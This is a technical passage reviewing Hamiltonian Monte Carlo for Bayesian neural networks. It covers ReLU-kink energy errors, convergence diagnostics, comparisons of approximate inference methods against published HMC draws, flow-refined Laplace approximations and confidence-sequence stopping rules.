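On these figures, a step five times as large would give three times as many accepted proposals for the same computation. But the test probably overstated how well large steps work, because a chain that never rejects drifts away from the posterior to a distribution produced by its own errors, and the recorded acceptance probabilities are for moves within that distribution.

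Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, quote a standard formula for the average acceptance probability on smooth posteriors in many dimensions, $2\Phi(-k\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $k$ depends on the posterior. If a step of 0.00001 gives 72% acceptance, the formula predicts that the algorithm would reject practically every proposal at 0.00005. The formula assumes independent, identically distributed weights, so the true figure for this network is uncertain, but the larger step is less advantageous than the table suggests.

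### Why the network has smooth units

A ReLU unit, $\max(0, x)$, has a kink at zero. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with the Swish unit, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which has a similar shape without the kink. They had found that the swap raised the acceptance rate without hurting the predictions. Dinh and colleagues later proved why kinks make HMC less efficient.

One leapfrog step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the total energy by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ in a network with smooth units, but usually by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ when it crosses a kink in a ReLU network. Halving the step size therefore cuts this error by a factor of eight with smooth units but usually only by a factor of two at a kink.

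As a one-dimensional example, suppose the potential energy is $|w|$, which has gradient −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. A puck moving right at speed 1 starts a quarter of a step to the left of zero and ends three quarters of a step to the right, so its potential energy rises by $\varepsilon/2$. The leapfrog method uses only the gradients at the two ends. These are opposite, so the two half-updates of the momentum cancel and the kinetic energy stays the same. The total energy therefore rises by $\varepsilon/2$, which is a numerical error.

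In the general case, let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the times the puck spends before and after the kink within a step, $r$ its momentum, and $\nabla U^-$ and $\nabla U^+$ the gradients just before and just after the kink. The energy error is

$$\Delta H = \frac{\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1}{2}\; r \cdot \big(\nabla U^+ - \nabla U^-\big) + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

The main error term vanishes only if the puck crosses the kink exactly halfway through the step or the change of slope is at right angles to its motion. Changing the derivative the software assigns to a ReLU at exactly zero doesn't help, because the error comes from the slopes on either side.

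A network has a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on or off for any training example, so a long path crosses many kinks, however small the steps. The errors on a path of fixed length therefore shrink only in proportion to the step size $\varepsilon$, rather than $\varepsilon^2$, as with smooth units.

Dinh and colleagues also proved that the sampler is still correct with ReLU units, since leapfrog steps remain reversible and preserve volume. But ReLU units slow it down, and the slowdown grows with the size of the network. To keep a constant acceptance rate with $d$ parameters, the step size has to shrink like $d^{-1/4}$ for smooth posteriors and like $d^{-1/2}$ for those with kinks. A hundred times as many parameters therefore require about three times as many leapfrog steps per path for a smooth posterior and ten times as many for one with kinks. The best acceptance rate also drops from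 65% to 45%. NUTS in Stan targets 80% by default, so its steps are too small for ReLU networks.

This is another reason Sheinkman and Wade's HMC runs on ReLU networks took so long. It doesn't explain why their intervals were too narrow, unless slow sampling also left the chains badly mixed.

### Whether the chains agreed

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted class probability on the test set. About 91% of the 100,000 probabilities (ten classes for each of 10,000 test images) had an R-hat below 1.1, compared with 98% for the film reviews. Most weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the three chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

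The customary R-hat limit of 1.1 is lax, but it was stricter here than it looks, because the formula in the appendix to the 2021 paper leaves out the square root and adds a small correction for the number of chains. With three chains of 240 draws, a value of 1.1 from this formula corresponds to about 1.04 from the usual one, which is still above the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. A probability is at the limit when the averages of the three chains differ about as much as the averages of three sets of 13 independent draws would. The chains agreed less well than that for 9% of the probabilities.

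Two other results suggest that the chains mixed well. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. If high barriers had kept each chain in a small part of the posterior, extra chains should have helped more. In a small regression with three clusters of training inputs, two chains gave almost identical curves and uncertainty bands, and the bands were wide in regions away from the data.

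Izmailov and colleagues also took the 1st, 51st and 101st draws of one chain and mapped the posterior density on the plane through all three. Each draw lay in what looked like a separate peak. Since one chain had reached all of them, the peaks must be connected through dimensions outside the plane. A single Gaussian, as in a Laplace approximation, cannot cover a region of that shape. The map through draws from three different chains looked more regular and symmetric, which suggests that each chain stayed in its own part of weight space.

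### The sceptics and a reply from one of the authors

Users of Stan discussed the run in a forum thread, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, and several doubted that it had converged. One objected to the R-hat limit of 1.1 and thought that so many values above it indicated non-convergence, even allowing for short chains. Another doubted that R-hat is reliable for models of this size. A third pointed out that a weight with no effect on the output follows its prior, so its R-hat will look perfect however badly the chains explore everything else. A large share of good R-hat values among the weights is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

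A more basic objection is that chains can agree on their predictions without sampling the posterior correctly. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a function that many different weights compute should get more probability than one that few compute. The chains could agree while spending too little time in the large regions of weight space, where functions that generalize well may be concentrated. That would be consistent with HMC's poor accuracy on artificially corrupted images, where even a single trained network often beat it.

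The objection is right that R-hat for predictions cannot prove that the sampling is correct, but it is less convincing if it assumes that the chains move easily between regions. The accept-or-reject step ensures that a chain moving freely among regions visits each in proportion to its probability. Sampling can go wrong when the chains rarely or never enter some regions, and if all three chains miss the same region, R-hat will be close to 1 for both the weights and the predictions. Large R-hat values for some weights are not a problem in themselves, since swapping hidden units can cause them without changing the predictions.

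Matthew Hoffman, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, replied in the forum thread and accepted most of the criticism. He compares the posterior of a large network to a shell of finely veined marble. The shell is the region that holds nearly all of the prior's probability. With 270,000 independent weights of standard deviation 0.447, a draw from the prior lies about 233 units from the origin, give or take 0.3, so the shell is extremely thin. The veins are the parts of the shell where the network classifies almost all the training images correctly with high confidence.

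If the veins are fine and evenly spread, each weight in well-mixed chains should have roughly its prior mean and variance, and an R-hat close to 1. As far as Hoffman could tell, the means and variances were as expected in the middle layers but less so near the input and the output. R-hat was too high for some weights, so he concluded that HMC fails to find paths between some of the basins. Swapped hidden units could not fully explain this, because swapping them doesn't change the predictions, and R-hat was also too high for some predictions.

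Hoffman wrote that he was not sure anyone had ever drawn an unbiased sample from such a posterior. He described the run as a science experiment and said HMC for these networks was "a lot less hopeless than I would have thought a few years ago".

He also thought that large networks are easier to sample than small ones because their loss surfaces have fewer obstacles. That would help explain why the chains on Papamarkou and colleagues' nine-parameter classifier disagreed so strongly, while chains on a network with 270,000 weights roughly agreed. It also makes it less certain that poor mixing narrowed the intervals of Sheinkman and Wade's widest networks.

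### Two measures of closeness

To compare HMC with faster methods, Izmailov and colleagues used the averaged class probabilities of each method on the 10,000 ordinary test images.

*Agreement* is the share of images for which two methods give the highest probability to the same class. It ignores how confident they are.

*Total variation* compares all ten probabilities. For one image it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\big|\hat p(y=j \mid x) - p(y=j \mid x)\big|,$$

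where $\hat p$ comes from HMC and $p$ from the other method, and the score is the average over images. It is the amount of probability one would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. If HMC gives a photo 70% for cat and 30% for dog, and another method gives 55% and 45%, the total variation is 0.15 and the two methods agree. If the other method gives 45% and 55%, it is 0.25 and they disagree.

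Both measures use averages over draws, so neither shows whether the draws vary as much as they should. On some test images, the probability of the true class was close to 1 for some of the published HMC draws and close to 0 for others. If the average for such an image is 0.6, a method that gives 0.6 on every draw would have a total variation of zero on that image. Yet it would attribute all of the uncertainty to noise, while HMC attributes nearly all of it to lack of knowledge. A function interval for that probability would run from near 0 to near 1 under HMC and have no width under the other method.

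### The scores on ordinary test images

SGLD and SGHMC in the table are the stochastic-gradient samplers from the one-dimensional comparisons. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum. The cyclical version repeatedly starts with large steps to reach a new region, then shrinks them to sample there. The preconditioned version also scales the steps for each weight. Epochs are per run, and the other figures are averages over three runs.

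| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 20.4 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 10,000 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 10,000 | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 10,000 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Preconditioned cyclical SGHMC | 10,000 | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
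| MFVI, 50 draws | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single trained network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Izmailov and colleagues compared each HMC chain with the average of the other two and found that they chose different classes for about 600 of the 10,000 images, an agreement of 94.0%. A faster method that sampled the posterior as well as an HMC chain does would therefore score about 94.0%, not 100%. A single trained network scores 85.5%. The deep ensemble closes about 70% of the gap between those two scores, cyclical SGHMC 84% and MFVI 38%.

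A method better than a single HMC chain could, however, exceed the 94.0% in the HMC row. If the errors of the three chains are independent, the exact posterior predictive distribution would have a total variation of about 0.035 from the average of all three, less than half of 0.074. Under the same assumption, removing the errors in the reference would lower the distance only from 0.099 to about 0.093 for cyclical SGHMC and from 0.136 to about 0.131 for MFVI. Most of the distance between these methods and HMC is therefore approximation error, unless all three chains share a bias.

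The HMC row also provides a better check on the chains than R-hat. If every test image were a coin toss between two classes, with each draw certain of one or the other, the average of $n$ independent draws would differ from the average of $2n$ others by a total variation of about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. For the 240 draws in a chain, that is 0.03. The measured value is 0.074, which corresponds to 44 independent draws per chain. Most test images are much easier than a coin toss, so the true number is probably lower. For the average prediction, the 720 draws are therefore equivalent to at most about 130 independent ones, and fewer if the chains are stuck in different regions. This supports the sceptics, though 130 draws would still be more than the ten or so that many HMC users could run on such a network.

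*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) measures agreement in the published draws more strictly, as the share of images on which all three chains choose the same class. When all three agree, each one also agrees with the average of the other two, so the share can't be above 94.0%. It could be as low as about 82% if each chain disagrees with the other two on a different 6% of the images.

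### What the comparison says about each method

A method's accuracy is a poor guide to how closely its predictions match HMC's. Cyclical SGHMC and HMC have the same accuracy, 89.6%, but choose different classes for one image in fourteen. Preconditioned SGHMC is two percentage points less accurate than SGLD, but its total variation from HMC is almost the same. Izmailov and colleagues tuned the stochastic-gradient methods for accuracy on validation data, so some might have come closer to HMC with other settings.

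On this evidence, a deep ensemble approximates Bayesian inference better than MFVI does, presumably because it covers several regions of weight space. A common view at the time was that MFVI was an approximation to Bayesian inference and a deep ensemble was an alternative to it. Izmailov and colleagues also write in their discussion that ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation, but their table shows the reverse, with 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC. These differences are small, and it would be fair to call the three methods equally close to HMC.

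None of the methods exactly matched HMC's confidence. The single network, the ensemble and MFVI were more confident than HMC, preconditioned SGHMC was slightly more confident, and SGLD was slightly less. HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy, so matching HMC more closely did not ensure better calibration. The ensemble and MFVI had the best-calibrated predictions. Someone who only wants reliable probabilities on images like the training images has no reason, from these results, to prefer the method closest to HMC.

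Averaging over many draws matters more for HMC than for an ensemble. A trained network has close to the lowest possible training loss, while HMC draws come from where most of the posterior probability is, at a higher training loss. Each draw is therefore a worse classifier than a trained network, and HMC does better only by averaging draws. Very short HMC runs are an inefficient way to classify, since ten draws take as much compute as training 1,400 networks and each draw is worse than any of those networks.

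### A competition to match HMC

The NeurIPS 2021 competition on approximate inference scored entries by how well their predictions matched those from HMC. According to the organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), a light track used only CIFAR-10, and an extended track added medical images and small regression problems with gaps in the training inputs. The organisers produced the HMC draws for each problem on hundreds of TPUs and published them afterwards.

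An early version of IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues later described in full, won both tracks. Like MFVI, IVON fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. MFVI fits them by ordinary gradient descent, which tends to be noisy and works poorly for large networks. IVON instead computes each $\sigma$ from an estimate of the curvature of the loss.

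At each training step, IVON draws weights $\theta$ from the current Gaussians and computes the usual gradient $g$ on a small batch. It then estimates the curvature in each weight as

$$\hat h = g\,\frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}$$

For a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta - m)^2$, the gradient is $h(\theta - m)$. The estimate is then $h(\theta-m)^2/\sigma^2$, which averages to $h$, the true curvature. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of these estimates and sets

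$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is usually the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, which stands in for the prior. A weight on which the loss depends strongly gets a narrow Gaussian, and a weight that hardly matters gets a width close to the prior's. Because the estimate reuses the ordinary gradient, it needs no extra pass through the network. Training a ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours with IVON and the same with the standard optimizers. A language model with 355 million parameters took 44.7 hours, against 37.5 with the optimizer AdamW.

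The competition entry, Multi-IVON, was an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians from separate runs. Shen and colleagues list the three best entries and a later rerun with the simplified version of IVON. The regression score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the output axis, so lower is better.

| Entry | CIFAR-10: agreement | CIFAR-10: total variation | Medical images: agreement | Medical images: total variation | Regression: Wasserstein distance |
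|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensembles | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |
| Multi-IVON, later version | 78.2% | 0.204 | 89.1% | 0.097 | 0.075 |

SWAG records a network's weights at intervals late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. Multi-SWAG repeats this for several networks. Sequential anchored ensembles are a type of deep ensemble.

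The winner's 78.7% can't be compared directly with the 91.5% of a plain ensemble in the 2021 paper, because the two numbers come from different networks. Entrants on the light track had to use an AlexNet-type model, an older and simpler design than ResNet-20. Judging the 78.7% would require knowing how well separate HMC chains agreed on that model, which the summary by Shen and colleagues does not include. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves, and the top three on CIFAR-10 are within 1.4 points of one another.

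The organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), finds that all the winning entries, out of hundreds of submissions, represented several modes of the posterior. It concludes that covering several modes is relatively important. But the winners also gave each mode a width or otherwise refined a plain ensemble, so their results don't show how much of their success came from having several modes and how much from describing each one well.

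### Newer methods against the same draws

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a range of methods and measured each method's total variation from the published HMC draws on ordinary and corrupted test images. Mixtures of several IVON or SWAG fits came closest to HMC. A single IVON fit, a single SWAG fit and Monte Carlo dropout also came closer than a deep ensemble. A last-layer Laplace approximation barely improved on a single trained network. They conclude that describing the width of one mode well matters most, and that including several modes helps further.

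This reverses the order from 2021, when the ensemble was clearly ahead of MFVI. IVON uses the same family of distributions as MFVI, so the family can't have been the main obstacle on this network, and the fitting method was at least part of it. The ensembles may also have differed, since Izmailov and colleagues used 50 members and ensembles usually have five to ten.

Using the HMC draws as the reference could also favour methods that describe one mode. If each HMC chain explores one connected region and seldom leaves it, the published draws cover three regions at most. An ensemble spread over more regions would then look further from HMC than it is from the true posterior. Seligmann and colleagues list the low agreement between chains as a limitation of their comparison. The difference between a single IVON fit and an ensemble is therefore less certain than the finding that mixtures of wide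 modes do best, which holds in both their study and the competition.

Methods that match HMC closely have also predicted well, though the two rankings sometimes differ. Shen and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 with a different training set-up from the HMC run. A mixture of five IVON fits reached 94.4% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.179, against 93.6% and 0.198 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.014 against 0.029 for the mixture. A single IVON fit was the least accurate, at 92.7%, but the best calibrated, at 0.008.

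The published draws still influence which networks people study. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025), which proposes a new sampler, uses the same ResNet-20 with FRN and Swish units because the HMC draws for it are public. Its samplers start from random weights and spend about 31 epochs on each of 100 draws, compared with 70,248 epochs for one HMC draw. Sampling this way takes about six times as much compute as ordinary training, so a researcher can repeat it with several seeds and settings. Nobody has repeated the HMC run like this, so the reference is the least replicated part of the comparison.

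## Ten HMC draws against ten thousand Laplace draws

Most Bayesian neural networks predict by averaging 10 to 30 draws. If the resulting probabilities are poor, there may be too few draws, or the draws may come from the wrong distribution. In *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022) tested which matters more by comparing ten draws from the better distribution (HMC) with ten thousand from the worse one (Laplace).

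They took one network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. In both, they kept all the trained weights fixed except those of the last layer. They then approximated the last layer's posterior with a Laplace approximation that used the exact curvature matrix, and with NUTS on the full training set. Both methods used the same prior and likelihood. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images. Lower is better for both. The row with 600 draws comes from their later experiments. The last row uses the same Laplace approximation but replaces the averaging with a formula.

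| Method | Draws | Fashion-MNIST: ECE | Fashion-MNIST: NLL | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 10,000 | 10.5% | 0.311 | 4.9% | 0.161 |
| HMC | 10 | 3.4% | 0.275 | 4.2% | 0.158 |
| HMC | 600 | 3.4% | 0.270 | 4.3% | 0.158 |
| Laplace with probit formula | none | 3.3% | 0.281 | 3.8% | 0.161 |

Ten HMC draws beat ten thousand Laplace draws on both datasets, clearly on Fashion-MNIST and narrowly on CIFAR-10. Ten thousand draws leave almost no Monte Carlo error, so the Laplace scores mainly reflect error in the Laplace approximation itself. Using sixty times as many HMC draws hardly changed the HMC scores. The number of draws was therefore not the main problem for average class probabilities.

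### Why ten draws cost so little

Let $p$ be the exact predictive probability of the true class and $v$ the variance of that probability from draw to draw. An average of $S$ independent draws has variance $v/S$. The logarithm curves downwards, so errors in either direction cost more than they gain, and the expected loss in log predictive density is about

$$\frac{v}{2Sp^2}$$

If the true class has a probability of 0.8 and its standard deviation across draws is 0.2, using ten draws instead of infinitely many adds about 0.003 to the expected log loss, and using a hundred adds about 0.0003. This added loss shrinks like $1/S$ for $S$ draws, while the error in the probability shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{S}$.

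Results from Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026) fit this rule closely. Their method for pruning image classifiers, *SoU-RHS*, fits a variational posterior to a network and then prunes it. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network's NLL was lower than an ordinary unpruned network's by 0.304 with one draw, 0.370 with two, 0.408 with five and 0.421 with ten. A shortfall proportional to $1/S$, fitted to the first two figures, predicts 0.410 and 0.423 for the other two. By the same rule, ten draws are within about 0.013 of what unlimited draws would give.

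Kristiadi and colleagues warn that even 100 draws can be inaccurate. They computed a two-class probability from 100 draws for each point on a large grid of means and spreads, and the worst error was 0.18. Errors that large should be rare, because a probability cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the average of 100 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.05.

### A single layer with a single peak

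The posterior in this experiment was easy for HMC to sample, and the average R-hat was about 1.00. With the other weights fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression, and its posterior under a Gaussian prior has exactly one peak. The comparison therefore tests how well a Gaussian describes the shape of one peak, not whether ten draws would represent the many peaks of a whole network's posterior. Neither HMC nor Laplace accounted for uncertainty in the earlier layers.

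The last row of the table does not fit well with the view that a better posterior explains the better calibration. The probit formula divides each class's output by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$, where $s$ is that output's standard deviation under the Laplace approximation, and converts the results to probabilities. With this formula, the same Gaussian was as well calibrated as HMC on Fashion-MNIST and slightly better calibrated on CIFAR-10. Kristiadi and colleagues think two errors cancelled. The formula ignores correlations between the outputs, which makes predictions more confident, while Laplace approximations of large networks are often not confident enough.

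Temperature scaling, a simpler remedy, also did well. It divides all the outputs of an ordinary trained network by one constant, usually chosen on validation data. Its NLL was 0.2694 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.1545 on CIFAR-10, against 0.2699 and 0.1581 for 600 HMC draws. HMC had the lower NLL on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, at 0.885 against 0.916.

### Bending a Gaussian with a normalizing flow

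Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that a better distribution helps more than extra draws, and propose a way to improve a Laplace approximation without running HMC. They transform the approximation with a *normalizing flow*, a chain of simple invertible functions that move the points of a distribution. They use radial flows, in which each function has a centre and moves the points around it closer or further away.

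The procedure starts from the Gaussian $q(\theta)$ over the last-layer weights. The flow $F$ turns a draw $\theta$ into $\tilde\theta = F(\theta)$, whose density is

$$\tilde q(\tilde\theta) = \frac{q(\theta)}{|\det J_F(\theta)|}$$

where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. The determinant measures how much the flow stretches the space around $\theta$, so if it doubles the volume of a small region, the density there halves. Because the new density has a formula, one can train the flow by gradient descent. Its parameters $\phi$ should maximize

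$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta \sim \tilde q_\phi}\big[\log p(D \mid \tilde\theta) + \log p(\tilde\theta)\big] + \mathbb{H}[\tilde q_\phi]$$

The bracket is minus the potential energy $U$ that HMC uses, so the first term pushes the distribution towards plausible weights. The second term, the entropy, keeps the distribution from concentrating on the single best set of weights. MFVI maximizes the same quantity but uses independent Gaussians, which cannot be skewed no matter how long they are trained. In a test with 50 data points and two weights, the exact posterior was skewed. The Laplace approximation put probability where the posterior has almost none, while the refined version had a shape similar to HMC's.

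To predict, one takes a draw from the Gaussian, passes it through the flow, and runs the last layer with the result. The rest of the network runs only once per image. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged over 20 draws.

Training a flow of five functions took 3.4 seconds per epoch on a consumer graphics card, and 20 epochs were enough, so refinement took just over a minute. Ten functions took 53% longer. Starting from the Laplace approximation saves time, since a flow that started from a standard normal distribution needed ten functions to predict about as well as a refined posterior with five. But the flow has to transform every weight it refines, so refining all the layers of a large network takes a lot of computation. The refined posterior also lacks the convenient formulas of a Gaussian, such as those for comparing models.

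### How close refinement comes to HMC

In the next table, distance is the maximum mean discrepancy between a method's last-layer draws and HMC's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. HMC used 600 draws and the other sampled methods used 20. Here the Laplace approximation set its own prior width, so its scores differ from those in the first table.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST: distance | Fashion-MNIST: NLL | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: NLL | CIFAR-100: distance | CIFAR-100: NLL |
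|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 1.093 | 0.3116 | 0.438 | 0.1698 | 0.416 | 0.9365 |
| Laplace | 0.418 | 0.3076 | 0.299 | 0.1672 | 0.063 | 0.9865 |
| Refined, 1 function | 0.356 | 0.2752 | 0.346 | 0.1616 | 0.063 | 0.9548 |
| Refined, 5 functions | 0.022 | 0.2699 | 0.290 | 0.1582 | 0.018 | 0.9073 |
| Refined, 30 functions | 0.012 | 0.2701 | 0.002 | 0.1581 | 0.020 | 0.9035 |
| HMC | 0 | 0.2699 | 0 | 0.1581 | 0 | 0.8849 |

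With five functions, the refined posterior matched HMC's NLL on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and closed 78% of the gap between Laplace and HMC on CIFAR-100. Its calibration error was within 0.2 percentage points of HMC's on all three datasets.

Kristiadi and colleagues report that methods closer to HMC in weight space also predict better. This holds loosely, and CIFAR-10 is an exception. Five functions were enough to match HMC's score there, although the weights were still nearly as far from HMC's as the plain Laplace approximation's were. Thirty functions closed that distance without changing the score. As in the one-dimensional regressions, matching HMC's score does not show that a method has matched its posterior.

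In text classification, the refined posterior nearly matched HMC on newsgroup posts (0.990 against 0.984), did slightly better than HMC on film reviews, and closed less than a third of the gap to HMC on short questions.

Refining a whole network worked less well. On Fashion-MNIST, Kristiadi and colleagues refined all of the roughly 40,000 weights in a small network with 50 hidden units. The Laplace approximation had an NLL of 0.360 and HMC had 0.291. Refinement with thirty functions lowered the Laplace figure to 0.343, which closed about a quarter of the gap. The HMC run is itself a doubtful reference, because its average R-hat was 1.096, just under the lax limit of 1.1.

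### Ninety draws on small regressions

Short HMC runs have also done well in regression. Izmailov and colleagues used five small UCI datasets covering concrete strength, yacht drag, Boston house prices, building energy use and naval propulsion. The network had 50 hidden units and two outputs, the predicted mean and standard deviation. For each of 20 random train-test splits, they ran a single chain, discarded 10 iterations and kept 90. The sampler rejected some proposals, so some of the 90 draws are repeats.

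HMC matched or beat every other method on log-likelihood for all five datasets, often by a wide margin. The other methods were a single trained network, SGLD, SWAG, a form of variational inference, and subspace inference, which samples within a few directions of weight space. HMC also matched or beat them on prediction error, except on the Boston house price dataset, where SWAG and subspace inference had slightly smaller errors. SGLD had 900 draws per chain, ten times as many as HMC. The scores for SWAG, subspace inference and the variational method came from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap.

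HMC produced few draws but took a lot of computation. If the path length followed the same rule as in the CIFAR-10 run, each iteration took about 50,000 leapfrog steps on four of the datasets. A hundred iterations would then take about five million passes over the training data, compared with 10,000 for SGLD.

### What these scores leave out

Kristiadi and colleagues scored class probabilities, and Izmailov and colleagues scored prediction error and average log-likelihood. Neither group measured the endpoints of a 90% interval, which depend on the few draws in the tails and take several times as many draws to estimate as the mean does. Ten draws can therefore give good class probabilities but function intervals that are too narrow.

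Sewell and Arakkal's software lets the user set a tolerance for an interval's endpoints, then chooses the number of draws needed to meet it. For a normal posterior, estimating the 5% point to within a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% probability takes about 1,700 independent draws, while estimating the mean as precisely takes 384. Their software samples from the standard models of applied statistics, for which each draw takes little compute.

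### Confidence sequences

Averages of class probabilities need far fewer draws, but the number depends on the input. An image that every draw classifies as a ship needs very few, while one whose two leading classes are almost tied may need hundreds. Denoodt and Hess vary the number of draws by input, using a method whose guarantee still holds when the results are checked repeatedly.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of draws fixed in advance. Someone who recomputes it after every draw and stops as soon as it looks convincing will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each draw is another chance to be misled. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each draw, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true mean. One can therefore decide when to stop based on the draws so far, and the interval at that point is still valid.

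Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct these intervals from imaginary bets. For every candidate value $m$ of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$. If the observations $y_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and the stakes are $\lambda_i$, the gambler's wealth after $t$ observations is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (y_i - m)\big)$$

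The gambler sets each stake before seeing the next observation. If $m$ is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So once the wealth reaches 20, one can discard $m$. For example, if $m$ is 0.5, every draw gives a probability of 0.8, and the stake is 1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 with each draw and passes 20 at the twelfth. The full method also bets in the other direction, in case the true mean is lower than $m$.

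A classifier with 100 classes has 100 means to track. The simplest correction splits the 5% error among them, so the wealth in a single class's game must reach 2,000 before we can discard a value. In *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences*, Denoodt, Hess and colleagues (2026) instead average the wealth across classes, so moderate evidence from several classes can add up. The resulting region has an awkward shape, and the number of evaluations needed to map it on a grid grows exponentially with the number of classes. They therefore compute a box around it. For each class, they assume that the wealth in all the other games is at its minimum, which can make the box larger than necessary but not too small. The box is never larger than the one from the simplest correction, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of classes.

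### Three stopping rules

Denoodt and Hess use these boxes to put a lower and an upper bound on each class probability. They tighten the bounds in two ways. A bound never loosens as draws accumulate, and the probabilities must sum to one, so high lower bounds for some classes push down the upper bounds of the rest. When to stop depends on what the user wants to know:

- For the most likely class, stop when the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.
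- For the full set of probabilities, stop when every estimate is within a chosen distance of both its bounds.
- For a threshold, such as whether any class has a probability of at least 90%, stop when some lower bound reaches the threshold or all upper bounds fall below it.

Each answer is correct with at least 95% probability if the rule stops. If the draws run out first, there is no guarantee.

They tested the first rule in a simulation with 500 inputs and three classes. About two thirds of the inputs were easy, with one class at 75%, and the rest were near ties, with the top two classes at 46% and 44%. The rule found the leading class for every input, but about a fifth of the inputs reached the limit of 400 draws without a guaranteed answer.

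The more realistic test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a Laplace approximation over all its weights. The exact average under this approximation can't be computed, so the reference was an average over 1,000 separate draws. The rule could use up to 200 draws for each of 1,000 test images. It checked its condition at only eight points because computing the box takes much longer than running the network once.

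| Method | Average draws per image | Same top class as the 1,000-draw average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 |
| Fixed | 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 |
| Fixed | 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 |
| Adaptive | 48.6 | 99.8% | 0.253 |

The rule stopped sampling for 89.9% of the images, half of them by the 24th draw, and every answer it stopped on matched the reference. The other 10.1% used 200 draws each, about 40% of all the draws.

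The adaptive rule is more useful when someone needs to know which predictions are settled than when they only need the predicted class. Thirty fixed draws took half the time and gave a different class from the adaptive rule's reference for only 16 images in 1,000. Most of those must be near ties, where the Laplace approximation gives the top classes nearly equal probability, so these disagreements probably have little effect on accuracy.

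The Gaussian in this test was also very narrow, because Denoodt and Hess chose a prior precision of 300,000, so no weight had a standard deviation above 0.002. HMC draws can disagree much more, as they did on some images in the CIFAR-10 run. A wider posterior would need more draws for the same certainty.

The three rules don't cover the endpoints of an interval, but the method could be extended to them. Each draw gives a 1 if its output lies below a chosen value and a 0 otherwise. The mean of this observation is the posterior probability that the output lies below that value, so a confidence sequence for the mean would show whether the value is below or above the 5% point.

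### Why the guarantee does not carry over to a chain

The guarantee covers Monte Carlo error only, so if the Laplace approximation is poor, the rule finds the wrong answer efficiently and certifies it.

The betting argument also requires the expected value of each new draw, given all the earlier ones, to equal the true mean. Independent draws from a Gaussian satisfy this. In an HMC chain, a draw that gives a high probability to "cat" tends to be followed by another that does the same. A gambler could use this pattern to win money betting against the true mean, and the method would then reject the correct value. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring draws, 49 draws carry about as much information on the mean as three independent ones. A chain stuck in one mode is worse, because the bounds narrow around that mode's average rather than the true mean.

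Adaptive stopping also saves less with HMC. A Laplace draw takes little computation beyond the pass through the network, so stopping early saves most of the work. HMC uses its computation to produce draws that are reused for every input, so the chain must run long enough for the hardest inputs.

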